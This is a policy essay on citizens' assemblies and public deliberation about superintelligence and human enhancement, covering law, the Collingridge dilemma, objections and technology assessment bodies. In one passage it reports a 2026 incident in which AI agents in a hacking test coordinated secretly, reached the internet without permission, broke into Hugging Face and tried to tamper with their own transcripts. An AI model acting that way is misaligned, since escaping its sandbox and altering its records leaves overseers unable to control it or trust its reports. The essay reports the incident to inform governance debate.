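# Democratic deliberation about superintelligence and human enhancement: overseeing organisations, elected representatives and schools

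## The two technologies and the case for asking the public

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Human enhancement is the use of science or technology to intervene in the body to improve a person's performance, whether or not this also treats an illness. Superintelligence does not yet exist and human enhancement exists mostly in modest forms, but either could change work, politics and family life for people who never asked for it. Governments usually take advice on new technologies from scientists and companies. Some have also turned to deliberation, in which citizens hear evidence, exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding what to recommend. Few institutions let citizens consider these two technologies together.

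### What the two technologies are

Any example of superintelligence has to be imaginary. Suppose a health ministry asks one system for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The system designs the drug, plans the trials, drafts the licence application and works out how to make the drug cheaply, doing each step better than the best human team. It could write tax law or plan a war equally well. That breadth separates it from a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else.

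Definitions of superintelligence vary. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced a call to prohibit superintelligence in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The announcement sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The background text to the same call, as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets it at "essentially all cognitive tasks". The difference would matter in a law because a system could meet the first definition well before the second.

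No publicly known system passes either in late 2026, though many leading AI companies have made superintelligence their stated goal for the coming decade. The subject has reached the United Nations. In one week of September 2026, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

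Enhancement is easier to picture: a healthy student takes Ritalin, a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, to concentrate before an exam. Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues (2009), in *Human Enhancement*, a study for the European Parliament, define enhancement as a "modification aimed at improving individual human performance" by means of "science-based or technology-based interventions in the human body". They leave out education, exercise, food and the ordinary use of tools. The improvement need not lift anyone above the average. They distinguish three classes of intervention:

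- Restorative or preventive interventions return a person to an earlier state of health or guard against its loss. Setting a broken leg is one. These do not count as enhancement.
- Therapeutic enhancements treat a condition and also take the patient beyond restoration. The study mentions the artificial legs of the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, which critics labelled "techno doping" until a ruling overturned the label.
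- Non-therapeutic enhancements have no illness to treat. The student's Ritalin belongs here, and so does a face-lift.

The borders are less firm than the list suggests. Coenen and colleagues count surgery on a cleft lip as enhancement, because the person was born with the lip and did not lose an earlier condition to disease or injury. Many parents and surgeons would call the same operation treatment. Engineering also blurs the line. In an example the study borrows from the philosopher Armin Grunwald, a manufacturer builds an artificial eye as good as a natural one, "eye 1.0", and its engineers then start on version 2.0, with night vision as an obvious feature to add. Unlike healing, which ends when the patient is well, such upgrades have no natural end. A rule that permits therapy and forbids enhancement would therefore leave much of the decision to whoever classifies the procedures.

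The latest news about enhancement concerns embryos. In a 2026 preprint, researchers including Nathan Treff of the company Nucleus Genomics reported that base editing, which swaps single DNA letters without cutting both strands, could correct harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency. They added that clinical use "remains premature", according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a US group that opposes heritable editing. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, reported scientists' alarm at two new ventures. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, soon closed, as did another firm, Bootstrap Bio, because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report carried by the Center. The Chinese scientist behind the first gene-edited babies served three years in prison, according to the Center's *A New Startup Wants to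 Edit Human Embryos*. All this work aimed, at least officially, to prevent disease. Making a child taller or cleverer would require the same basic tools and far better knowledge of which genes to change.

Embryo selection changes no genes. A clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose one, so the practice sits outside the letter of the 2009 definition, although Coenen and colleagues study it as a possible basis for later enhancements. Here the technique to watch is the polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genes. The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) notes the growing use of such scores in genetic testing generally. (The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.)

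In 2009, Coenen and colleagues found little evidence that any pill improved thinking in healthy people, except for some short-lived gains in people who were short of sleep or under stress. At the time, doctors used deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers were testing it for severe depression. Because these findings are seventeen years old, anyone who convenes citizens on the subject now should commission a fresh review first.

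### Why neither is a private matter

Van Keulen and van Est argue in *Why human enhancement technology requires technological citizenship* that discussing enhancement as a personal right, as people often do, misses most of what is at stake. They borrow an example from Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz. One car gets its driver across town faster than a bicycle, but when everyone drives, the bicycle may be faster, and worldwide car use brings an oil economy and climate change. Ritalin could also have effects beyond the individual user. One student who takes it may gain an edge, but if half the class takes it, the other students have to decide whether to take it too, a choice they did not ask for.

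Superintelligence would affect bystanders more directly than human enhancement, since one developer's decision could put everyone at risk. The concerns behind the call for a prohibition range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

Both technologies also raise concerns about permanence, though only some enhancements are permanent. The fear about superintelligence is that people could lose control of a system and be unable to switch it off or correct it. The effect of an enhancement pill wears off, but an edit to an embryo passes to descendants. This is why van Keulen and van Est call such edits irreversible and ask whether the human genome is a common heritage. Organisers who describe "enhancement" as irreversible without saying which kind will mislead their participants.

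Experts disagree about these matters. Coenen and colleagues found that participants in the enhancement debate differed over both the state of existing research and its prospects. Research cannot settle the whole dispute, because it can measure whether a gene edit worked but not whether people ought to want one. Transhumanists want technology to remake human biology, while their opponents, whom the study calls bioconservatives, want to protect the human condition as it is. The same disagreement appears in the debate about AI. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration from 2026, attacks an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself", a phrase that covers both technologies.

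### One question, asked four ways

"Asking the public" can mean very different things, even on a single question such as whether the law should let parents edit an embryo's genes to improve the child's memory.

| Form | What happens | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | A polling company puts the question to 1,000 adults, who answer yes, no or don't know in under a minute. | How first answers divide across the population |
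| Consultation | A ministry publishes a draft rule and invites comments for twelve weeks. Clinics, disability groups, churches and some individuals write in. | Arguments and technical detail from those who chose to reply |
| Referendum | Every voter may mark yes or no on a ballot paper. | A decision, or formal advice, from the electorate |
| Deliberation | A lottery picks 100 residents. Over several weekends they question geneticists, parents and disabled people, then argue it out. | Recommendations with reasons and conditions attached |

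One woman could take part in all four and answer differently each time. The pollster does not tell her that no clinic can do what the question describes, but she learns this in the deliberation. She may also notice that the question contains two others, whether to allow heritable edits at all and whether memory is a good reason for one. Her group can answer "only for serious disease, and only with a public register", which a ballot paper with two boxes does not allow. She leaves with a considered opinion, meaning one formed after information and discussion. But only 100 people out of millions heard that information, so their answer lacks the authority of a referendum.

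FLI's own polling shows how people's first answers can be taken to mean more than they do. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, used the last figure to claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% seems to be everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% think superhuman AI should never be developed. Safety alone would not satisfy that group, and we cannot tell from the percentage what would.

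Official documents use the looser term "public debate", which in the Council of Europe's *Guide to Public Debate on Human Rights and Biomedicine* covers all the exchanges outside professional life through which people explore and resolve their differing interests. The three aims are to raise awareness, promote discussion and consult the public before policy decisions. A television series might raise awareness, while a citizens' assembly might serve the other two aims. According to the guide, public debate is not expected to produce final agreement.

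### Reasons for asking

Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, requires free and informed consent before any medical intervention and lets the patient withdraw it at any time. This rule breaks down when an intervention affects more people than the patient. An embryo cannot consent to an edit, nor can its grandchildren, and nobody could withdraw from a world that contained a superintelligence. Public deliberation is a partial substitute, because those who would bear the risk can at least argue about it before someone imposes it. It is only partial because a majority may accept a risk that a minority refuses, and future people cannot take part.

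Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, complained in Hardin's announcement that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that FLI had asked, which it did through a poll of Americans.

Citizens also know things that experts do not. A geneticist can explain what an edit does to a cell, but Coenen and colleagues observe that the line between a disease and an unwanted trait depends partly on the views of those who undergo the intervention. People who live with a condition may not regard it as a defect. The Council of Europe's *The need for public debate* treats the public as a source of information for setting standards, as well as an audience for them. This reason applies only partly to superintelligence, since nobody has lived with such a system. Nurses and teachers can still say which decisions should stay with a person, a question on which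 AI developers have no special expertise.

Politicians most readily cite trust as a reason for consulting the public. Schennach (2020), in *Ethics in science and technology*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, argues that trust in institutions has fallen, perhaps because they have failed to prevent crises, and that parliaments legislate after a technology has arrived instead of steering it. Public debate is supposed to help with both problems, but it could also do harm. Schennach warns against "window-dressing", and citizens who give up their weekends to take part have new reason for distrust if a ministry then ignores them. Critics raise further objections, including that most people lack the time or knowledge for such questions.

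### Two formal demands for public involvement

Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention requires the states that ratify it to see to it that the fundamental questions arising from biology and medicine receive "appropriate public discussion" in the light of their medical, social, economic, ethical and legal implications. These states must also hold "appropriate consultation" on possible applications.

Much depends on how states interpret the word "appropriate". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* leaves them free to select the procedure and offers ethics committees and the teaching of ethics as examples, so a government could claim that a panel of professors was enough to comply. The report also describes discussion and consultation as "recommended", which is weaker than the treaty's "shall". The later guide uses stronger language, describing an obligation to let people "make their opinions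 count". Enforcement is weak because the Convention gives individuals no right to bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, although the Council's Secretary General can ask a state to explain how its law puts any article into effect.

Coverage is also incomplete. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) showed 31 ratifications on 14 November 2025. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, where Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio set up, had not signed.

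Article 13 of the same treaty permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and never with the aim of altering the genome of descendants. Citizens of a state bound by that article can still debate heritable enhancement, but they should be told on the first day that the state could not lawfully act on a recommendation to allow it unless the parties amended the treaty or the state left it.

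Superintelligence falls outside Article 28, which concerns biology and medicine. In May 2020 Schennach's committee unanimously adopted a draft resolution to extend the principle beyond medicine to "converging technologies", a term that covers information technology and cognitive science. The Council's plan for 2026 to 2030 still ties its help with Article 28 to developments in biomedicine and health, including AI in healthcare. An AI company with no medical business has no comparable duty under the Convention to face public discussion.

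The other demand comes from campaigners and has no legal force. The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI launched in October 2025, is one sentence long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

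The second condition is unusual because, read literally, it would keep the prohibition in place even for a system that every scientist considered safe, if the public still did not want it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers only the first condition. The second amounts to a public veto, but the text includes no procedure for using it. It does not specify whether "public" means Americans or everyone, what share counts as strong, who would judge, or whether a poll would be enough.

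FLI has also left the condition out of some of its later requests. In September 2026, Aguirre listed four things every government must do at once, none of which requires it to consult its citizens: license AI companies, impose liability for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market.

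## Deciding what the public should decide, and when

The Statement on Superintelligence demands public buy-in without specifying when to seek it or which decisions the public should make. The timing is harder to settle. Citizens who deliberate early in a technology's development have to guess at its effects. If they deliberate after the effects are clear, patients may already have brain implants, or companies may have built their businesses on the technology.

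### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, framed this problem in the way policymakers still discuss it. Early on, a society can easily steer a technology but knows too little about its possible harms to justify the effort. Later the harms are obvious, but people and businesses have come to depend on the technology. A town council in 1900 could have kept cars out of the centre with a single by-law, but it had not yet seen the congestion they would cause. By 1970 it had many reasons to act, but suburbs, shops and jobs relied on driving.

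*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the remedies he proposed, most of which make mistakes easier to undo. A society can, for example, keep several technical options open, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, or choose projects with low fixed costs when it cannot tell what a change of course would cost. These choices give up some economies of scale. They also make the task more manageable for citizens, who can ask how long it would take to notice a mistake and how hard it would be to reverse, without having to predict the future of brain implants.

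*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, credits industrial democracies with remarkable success against pollution and accidents, although the rules usually came late, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Control worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes, or where engineers could build caution into a few well-run systems, as in civil aviation. It has been harder where the harm depends on how people respond to an invention, or where the technology is a loosely defined set of abilities with many uses. General-purpose AI fits the last description. The article adds that late control succeeds only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Loss of control over a superintelligence could be both, and an edit to an embryo could be irreversible, so the public should be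 asked about these cases early.

### The dilemma in a brain implant

On 13 July 2026, a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai received a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine. The patient's hand had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, calls it the world's first commercial implant of an invasive interface with a regulator's approval. The device, Neuracle Technology's NEO system, had obtained its Chinese registration four months earlier. Ruberry (2026), in *China ramps up brain computer interface push*, reports that China has approved a series of such devices this year to compete with Elon Musk's company Neuralink. NEO is not an enhancement under the European Parliament study's definition because it restores a lost function, but a similar device that let a healthy person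 control a computer by thought would be.

Because these implants have so few commercial patients, a regulator could still easily attach conditions to them. It could require the maker to put money aside for repairs, or forbid employers to ask for the brain data. But nobody knows yet whether healthy people will want an implant or employers will come to expect one.

Trials of earlier implants show what happens when deliberation starts late. *The ethics of explantation* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression in which participants who had improved could keep the implant only if they paid for it themselves or found a donor. Most sponsors of brain-implant trials pay for neither removal nor a rechargeable battery. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, includes a case in which patients had to have their devices removed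 because the trial was short of money, although they were willing to take out second mortgages to keep them. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* warns that manufacturers may also discontinue the software or go out of business. Patients may then lose abilities they had regained. *Consent in flux* summarises a study in which Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues examined the views of 23 researchers and 21 patients and found no clear standard on whether patients should keep an experimental device after a trial.

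All of this was foreseeable, because batteries run down and companies fail. A citizens' assembly could decide today who should pay for upkeep. It could consider, for instance, Joseph Fins's proposal that whoever implants a device in a trial owes the patient continuing care and must pay for it. Use by healthy people is harder to judge now, because much of the harm would depend on how employers, schools and rivals react. An assembly could commit to revisiting that question before a set event, such as a regulator's approval of the first implant for people with no medical need.

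*The present and future of neural interfaces* similarly proposes a map that groups ethical risks by when they are likely to appear. The map is meant to stop people panicking over harms that may be decades away and to stop regulators postponing rules they need now.

### The dilemma in AI that does AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. An "intelligence explosion" would follow if better AI did better research, which produced still better AI, until years of progress took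 months or less.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each advance enlarges the AI workforce but also makes the next advance harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and five years' progress would happen while an assembly met for six months.

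Several obstacles could slow the automation of AI research. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye answered "not yet". They asked AI agents to invent a training technique to match one from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had not seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of its gains. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, treats both the extent and the speed of automation as uncertain, but warns that automation could outpace efforts to measure risks and test safeguards.

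This is the early stage of the dilemma, when the effects are uncertain but development is still fairly easy to steer. For example, a government could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, which current rules mostly don't cover. Later, it might have to halt systems that a company's whole research programme depended on. By then, the company's staff might also have lost the expertise to find and fix problems because they no longer did the research themselves. The late stage could be over within months, leaving the public little time to see the effects and still change course.

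Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence arrives. An assembly can do the same by deciding, for example, that if AI passes a certain level of independence in research, the company must stop until outsiders have checked its safeguards. The condition should specify what a system can do. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on AI governance, reports that Maas has doubts about banning AI techniques, many of which also have harmless uses, and prefers to focus on capabilities. A rule about "systems that can complete a research project without people" could still apply after training methods had changed several times.

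### Upstream engagement and its weakness

One common response to the dilemma is upstream engagement, which involves the public while researchers and funders are still choosing a direction, before there are products to regulate. It belongs to a wider movement for "responsible innovation", whose language the European Commission and some British and American research funders have adopted. The need is clear in neurotechnology. *Human enhancement through the lens of experimental and speculative neurotechnologies* (Teunisse, Youssef and Schmidt, 2019) found that debate about using neurotechnology for enhancement was largely confined to engineers, science-fiction enthusiasts and a small circle of academics.

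Early public debate often fails to influence decisions. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* observes that policymakers in some countries have made substantial efforts to open up debate on emerging technologies, but that these efforts have typically been unconnected to any policy or scientific response. Genus and Stirling report a related criticism, that the important commitments are made elsewhere, often even earlier. For example, an assembly might spend four weekends on whether AI should run its own research after a ministry has already promised the electricity for the data centre. Organisers can check for this before they recruit anyone by trying to name the pending decision, who will make it and when. If they cannot, the event may still educate people, but they should not advertise it as a way to steer the technology.

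Meeting early also doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Collingridge wanted debate about a technology to continue for as long as possible, including after the technology was in wide use, and accepted that this might sometimes mean reversing deep commitments. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain influence over the result.

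### Four jobs for a citizens' assembly

The right time for the public to decide also depends on the task. In the forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026), Xiyue separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance. The distinction also applies to implants.

| Job | Example with AI agents | Example with a brain implant | Suits lay citizens? |
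|---|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risk | How much freedom may a company give to agents that work unattended? | May healthy adults have one, and who pays for its upkeep? | Yes |
| Diagnose a technical incident | How did the agents get onto the internet? | Why did the devices fail after an update? | No |
| Choose an emergency response | Should the company shut down every agent tonight? | Should doctors switch the devices off? | Only by setting limits in advance |
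| Review legitimacy afterwards | Did the company and its regulator act properly? | Did the maker and its regulator act properly? | Yes |

Lay citizens suit the first job because it concerns what a society wants and how much risk it will accept to get it. The job doesn't involve solving an urgent technical problem, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage. Xiyue's model is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while weighing who should carry the burden. However, an assembly on superintelligence would not have an agreed target to start from. It would have to state its values precisely enough for a regulator to enforce, for example as "no unattended agents until an outside auditor has tried to break the containment" rather than "AI should be safe".

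The Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 shows why diagnosis is different. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A hundred residents could not have worked this out from computer logs, and the intruders would have left long before anyone could be invited to an assembly by lottery. Xiyue adds that telling an assembly enough to make the diagnosis could spread dangerous information.

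An emergency leaves no time for an assembly either, but democratic legitimacy still requires limits on what officials may do. Xiyue proposes that citizens set those limits beforehand. They might let a regulator disconnect a data centre for three days without a court order, provided that it publishes its reasons within a week. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare emergency plans, but warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except a favourite. That danger is a good reason to let people outside government help set the limits.

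In the last job, citizens review whether institutions acted legitimately by comparing what the institutions did with the norms agreed beforehand. Xiyue does not discuss how reviewers would get the evidence. Much of the information about automated AI research exists only inside companies, so a review panel with no power to demand documents would have to rely on the companies' public statements. Xiyue supports the four-way division with reasoning and one French example, but offers no trial of assemblies doing these jobs.

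### "Citizens lack the competence"

Critics raise at least five objections to giving the public any of these jobs. Each limits what deliberation should be used for, and the objections about races and liberty rule out some questions altogether, but none is a reason to abandon deliberation.

According to the competence objection, people must understand how a technology works to make sound decisions about it. Most citizens do not understand neural networks or neurosurgery, and a few weekends of briefing will not make them experts. Critics conclude that citizens should leave the decisions to experts.

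The opening claim is true of diagnosis but much less true of choices about values. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that citizens can discuss whether predictive policing should exist without understanding how neural networks learn, just as they debate transport policy without studying engines. Experts also have failings. Collingridge thought them prone to optimism and to serving the large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

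Still, values and facts do not separate as neatly as O'Sullivan's comparison implies. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe might refuse one in ten, and citizens cannot work out for themselves which figure is nearer the truth. Experts may also disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. An assembly can respond by saying what it would accept at each level of risk. So the objection rules out asking citizens for a diagnosis and makes the choice of expert witnesses more important, but citizens can still judge what is worth risking.

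### "AI moves faster than assemblies"

1. Organisers need months to recruit, brief and hear an assembly.
2. AI can change greatly in that time.
3. Advice that arrives after the decision is useless.
4. So assemblies are the wrong tool for AI.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that traditional deliberative processes "prove ill-equipped for the speed and complexity" of the technology. But parliaments and courts also take months, sometimes years. If slowness disqualified assemblies, it would disqualify parliaments and courts too, and the decisions would fall to whoever can act within days, which in practice means the companies.

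An assembly can give its views about acceptable risk before events begin, though the argument also assumes that the public must answer afterwards. These views change more slowly than software. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations under which AI would handle months-long research projects by mid-2028, so an assembly that began in early 2027 could report well before then. Participants cannot foresee every new AI ability, so their recommendations should have an expiry date, and faster forms of consultation may help to update them.

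Speed is therefore a reason to convene assemblies early and not to use them during emergencies. It is a weaker objection to deliberating about implants, because each new user needs an operation, so the technology cannot spread quickly.

### "One country's decision is useless in a race"

1. Several countries and companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. If one country stops, the others will continue.
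3. The dangers would reach everyone, whoever built the system.
4. So a country whose citizens vote to stop gives up the benefits and is no safer.

This objection is partly right. An assembly asked only whether its own country should stop could give a careful answer that protected nobody. But the claim that other countries will continue is weaker than it looks, because it treats their conduct as fixed when states can bargain over it. Chan and colleagues urge states to negotiate agreements and develop ways to verify compliance. Citizens could then say what their government should offer, what proof it should demand and what it should do if a rival cheats. A country that hosts a leading AI company would have much more to bargain with than one that hosts none.

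O'Sullivan argues that the story of a race prevents any real pause or public deliberation, because every company can justify its haste by pointing to a less careful rival. Decades earlier, Collingridge similarly thought that competition reduces the number of options and makes the people in charge less critical, so they end up perfecting one path and stop looking for others. On that view, a race is a reason to seek outside opinion, although it also makes governments less likely to listen.

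A national decision can achieve more on enhancement than on superintelligence. A government can require implant makers to fund repairs in its own country, and patients there benefit at once, whatever other countries do. Some citizens may still travel abroad for a forbidden procedure, and workers may have to compete with enhanced foreigners. Diplomacy has offered little help with these problems so far. *Cognitive frontiers* reports that no binding international framework for neurotechnology existed at the end of 2025.

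### "Enhancement is a private liberty"

Transhumanists often regard the majority's opinion of their plans as irrelevant. They argue that adults may do as they like with their own bodies so long as they harm nobody else, and that an enhancement changes the body of the person who chose it, so the majority has no more say in it than in a tattoo. Samantha Atkins, a transhumanist whose comments appear in Transpolitica's *Superdemocracy*, also saw little hope of persuading whole countries, because she had seen votes in which only about 70% of transhumanists agreed that ending ageing would be good. She preferred "the freedom to act without waiting for the majority to agree".

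In reply, *Superdemocracy*, also written by a transhumanist, accepts that groups with their own enhancements should have some autonomy, but argues that a broader democratic agreement is necessary where one group's activities affect another's. The classroom where half the students take Ritalin is such a case. Embryo editing is a clearer one, since the person whose body changes did not choose it.

In *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press), Susan Levin argues that transhumanists praise personal choice when they want to distance themselves from eugenics, the historical attempts to improve humanity's inherited traits, often by force. But she says their case that people ought to enhance themselves relies on overall welfare, which leaves little room for refusal. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that people are morally required to enhance their altruism and sense of justice biologically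 to avoid human extinction, and by their reasoning nobody could be exempt. Nick Bostrom, on Levin's reading, favours pressure through insurance, health care and education to prepare society for legal mandates.

Levin's criticism weakens those authors' case more than that of Atkins, who appeals to liberty alone. Savulescu and Guy Kahane also deny that a parent's moral duty to have the child with the best prospects should become law. Levin answers that welfare arguments cannot keep the moral duty separate from a legal one, but many people believe in moral duties that they would not want enforced by law. She does show that personal liberty may need protection from enthusiasts for enhancement as well as from their opponents.

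Kompridis (2009), in *Technology's Challenge to Democracy*, thinks that everyone should have a say in what kind of beings people become, and that by treating enhancement as an individual choice, society is already settling that question "without consultation or consent". He does not expect public discussion to produce agreement, and wants it mainly to show what is at stake in each answer. His argument is a sound case for holding that discussion, but it does not give a majority the right to forbid enhancement.

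The liberty objection therefore holds where an informed adult chooses a reversible enhancement that hardly affects anyone else, and an assembly should have no veto over that choice. It can still help decide which enhancements meet that description and what rules should govern the rest.

### "Superintelligence is an industry story"

O'Sullivan objects to the focus on superintelligence. He writes that the loudest warnings about it come from the people building AI, and that a well-funded movement has carried the idea into government. In his view, the story benefits AI companies by making them look like humanity's indispensable guardians and making ordinary regulation seem trivial. It also draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices monitor their bathroom breaks. A critic could add that an assembly on superintelligence would lend the story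 democratic legitimacy.

O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses of AI such as facial recognition, and he counts even the pursuit of human-level AI among the value choices that belong to the public. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions of such AI are "all over the map". That is a good reason to give participants a definition at the start.

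The evidence on O'Sullivan's central claim is mixed. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the industry helps to write the warnings. But university researchers also contributed to the paper, and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence hardly serves the companies' interests, since it is meant to stop them from building it. A company's motives for repeating a prediction also do not make the prediction false. O'Sullivan called superintelligence "theoretical" in December 2025, and it still does not exist. But within a year, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test.

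The complaint that debating superintelligence draws attention away from more immediate problems still stands, and organisers can act on it. They can publish who paid for the event, invite a warehouse worker to give evidence alongside an AI researcher, and leave participants free to conclude that a law on workplace surveillance is more urgent than one on superintelligence.

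## Choosing the organisation that runs and oversees the process

Before a citizens' assembly begins, an organisation raises the money, sends the invitations and chooses the speakers. It can bias the result without lying, for instance by inviting four implant surgeons and one patient to speak. When the assembly ends, the same organisation usually has to present the recommendations to people with the power to act on them. It is hard for one organisation to be both independent enough to choose speakers fairly and close enough to those people to get the recommendations considered.

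### Assessing, convening and regulating

An overseeing organisation can have up to three jobs. It may assess a technology by studying what the technology does and is likely to do. It may convene citizens to deliberate. It may also regulate the technology through licences, inspections and bans.

Suppose a country gives all three jobs to one Brain Implant Agency. In 2027 the agency approves an implant for paralysed patients. In 2029 it invites 100 citizens to consider whether healthy adults may have one too, and gives them a briefing based on its own safety assessment. Several participants ask whether anyone inspected the factory properly. The people who can answer and the people who choose the witnesses all work for the agency, which will later decide which recommendations to adopt. The staff are honest and believe they did a good job in 2027, but nobody from outside tests that belief. The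 agency also needs data, and perhaps fees, from the implant makers, which gives it a reason to avoid a public quarrel with them.

Complete separation also has drawbacks. An assessor with no powers is easy to ignore, and a convener with no technical staff has to rely on others for its facts. One body can fairly easily both assess and convene, provided that its own study is not the only evidence participants hear. Combining convening with regulating is harder. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, did all three jobs in the case of mitochondrial donation, but Parliament voted on whether to allow the treatment before the HFEA could license it. A vote like that adds a decision by an outside body between the public consultation and the licensing.

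### How the existing bodies differ

| Body | Mandate | Main funding | Who picks the topics | Route to lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), United States, 1972–1995 | Give early warning of a technology's good and bad effects | Congress | Committee chairs, a board of legislators, or the director after consulting the board | Worked directly for Congress |
| STOA, European Parliament | Study scientific and technological options | The Parliament | A panel of its members | Reports to those members |
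| TAB, Germany | Assess technologies for the Bundestag, the federal parliament | The Bundestag | The committee responsible for research | Reports to that committee |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Research and public debate on science and technology | The education ministry | Its own board | Advises parliament from outside |
| TA-SWISS, Switzerland | Assess technologies for parliament and the public | Federal money, through the Swiss academies | Its own steering committee | Studies and briefings |
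| Danish Board of Technology, 1995–2012 | Assess technology and promote public debate | A yearly state grant | Its own board | Advice and an annual report |
| HFEA, United Kingdom | License and inspect fertility clinics and embryo research | Mostly fees from clinics | The law fixes its main duties | Through health ministers |

The parliamentary offices have the best access, because the people who ordered a study have some reason to read it. But they mostly study what legislators already want to know about. Germany reduces this problem by contracting the work out. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run TAB, so members of parliament who dislike a finding don't employ the people who wrote it. Burchardt (2011), who then chaired the Bundestag's research committee, wrote that its members valued being able to draw on TAB in "complex and contested issues". STOA also hires outsiders,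 and its 2009 enhancement study carried a notice that the opinions in it were not necessarily the Parliament's.

Rathenau and TA-SWISS can study a subject before any committee asks them to, which suits technologies at an early stage. But when no committee has asked for the work, they have to persuade people to read it. Both have experience convening the public, so they are better suited than the parliamentary offices to run an assembly on superintelligence or enhancement.

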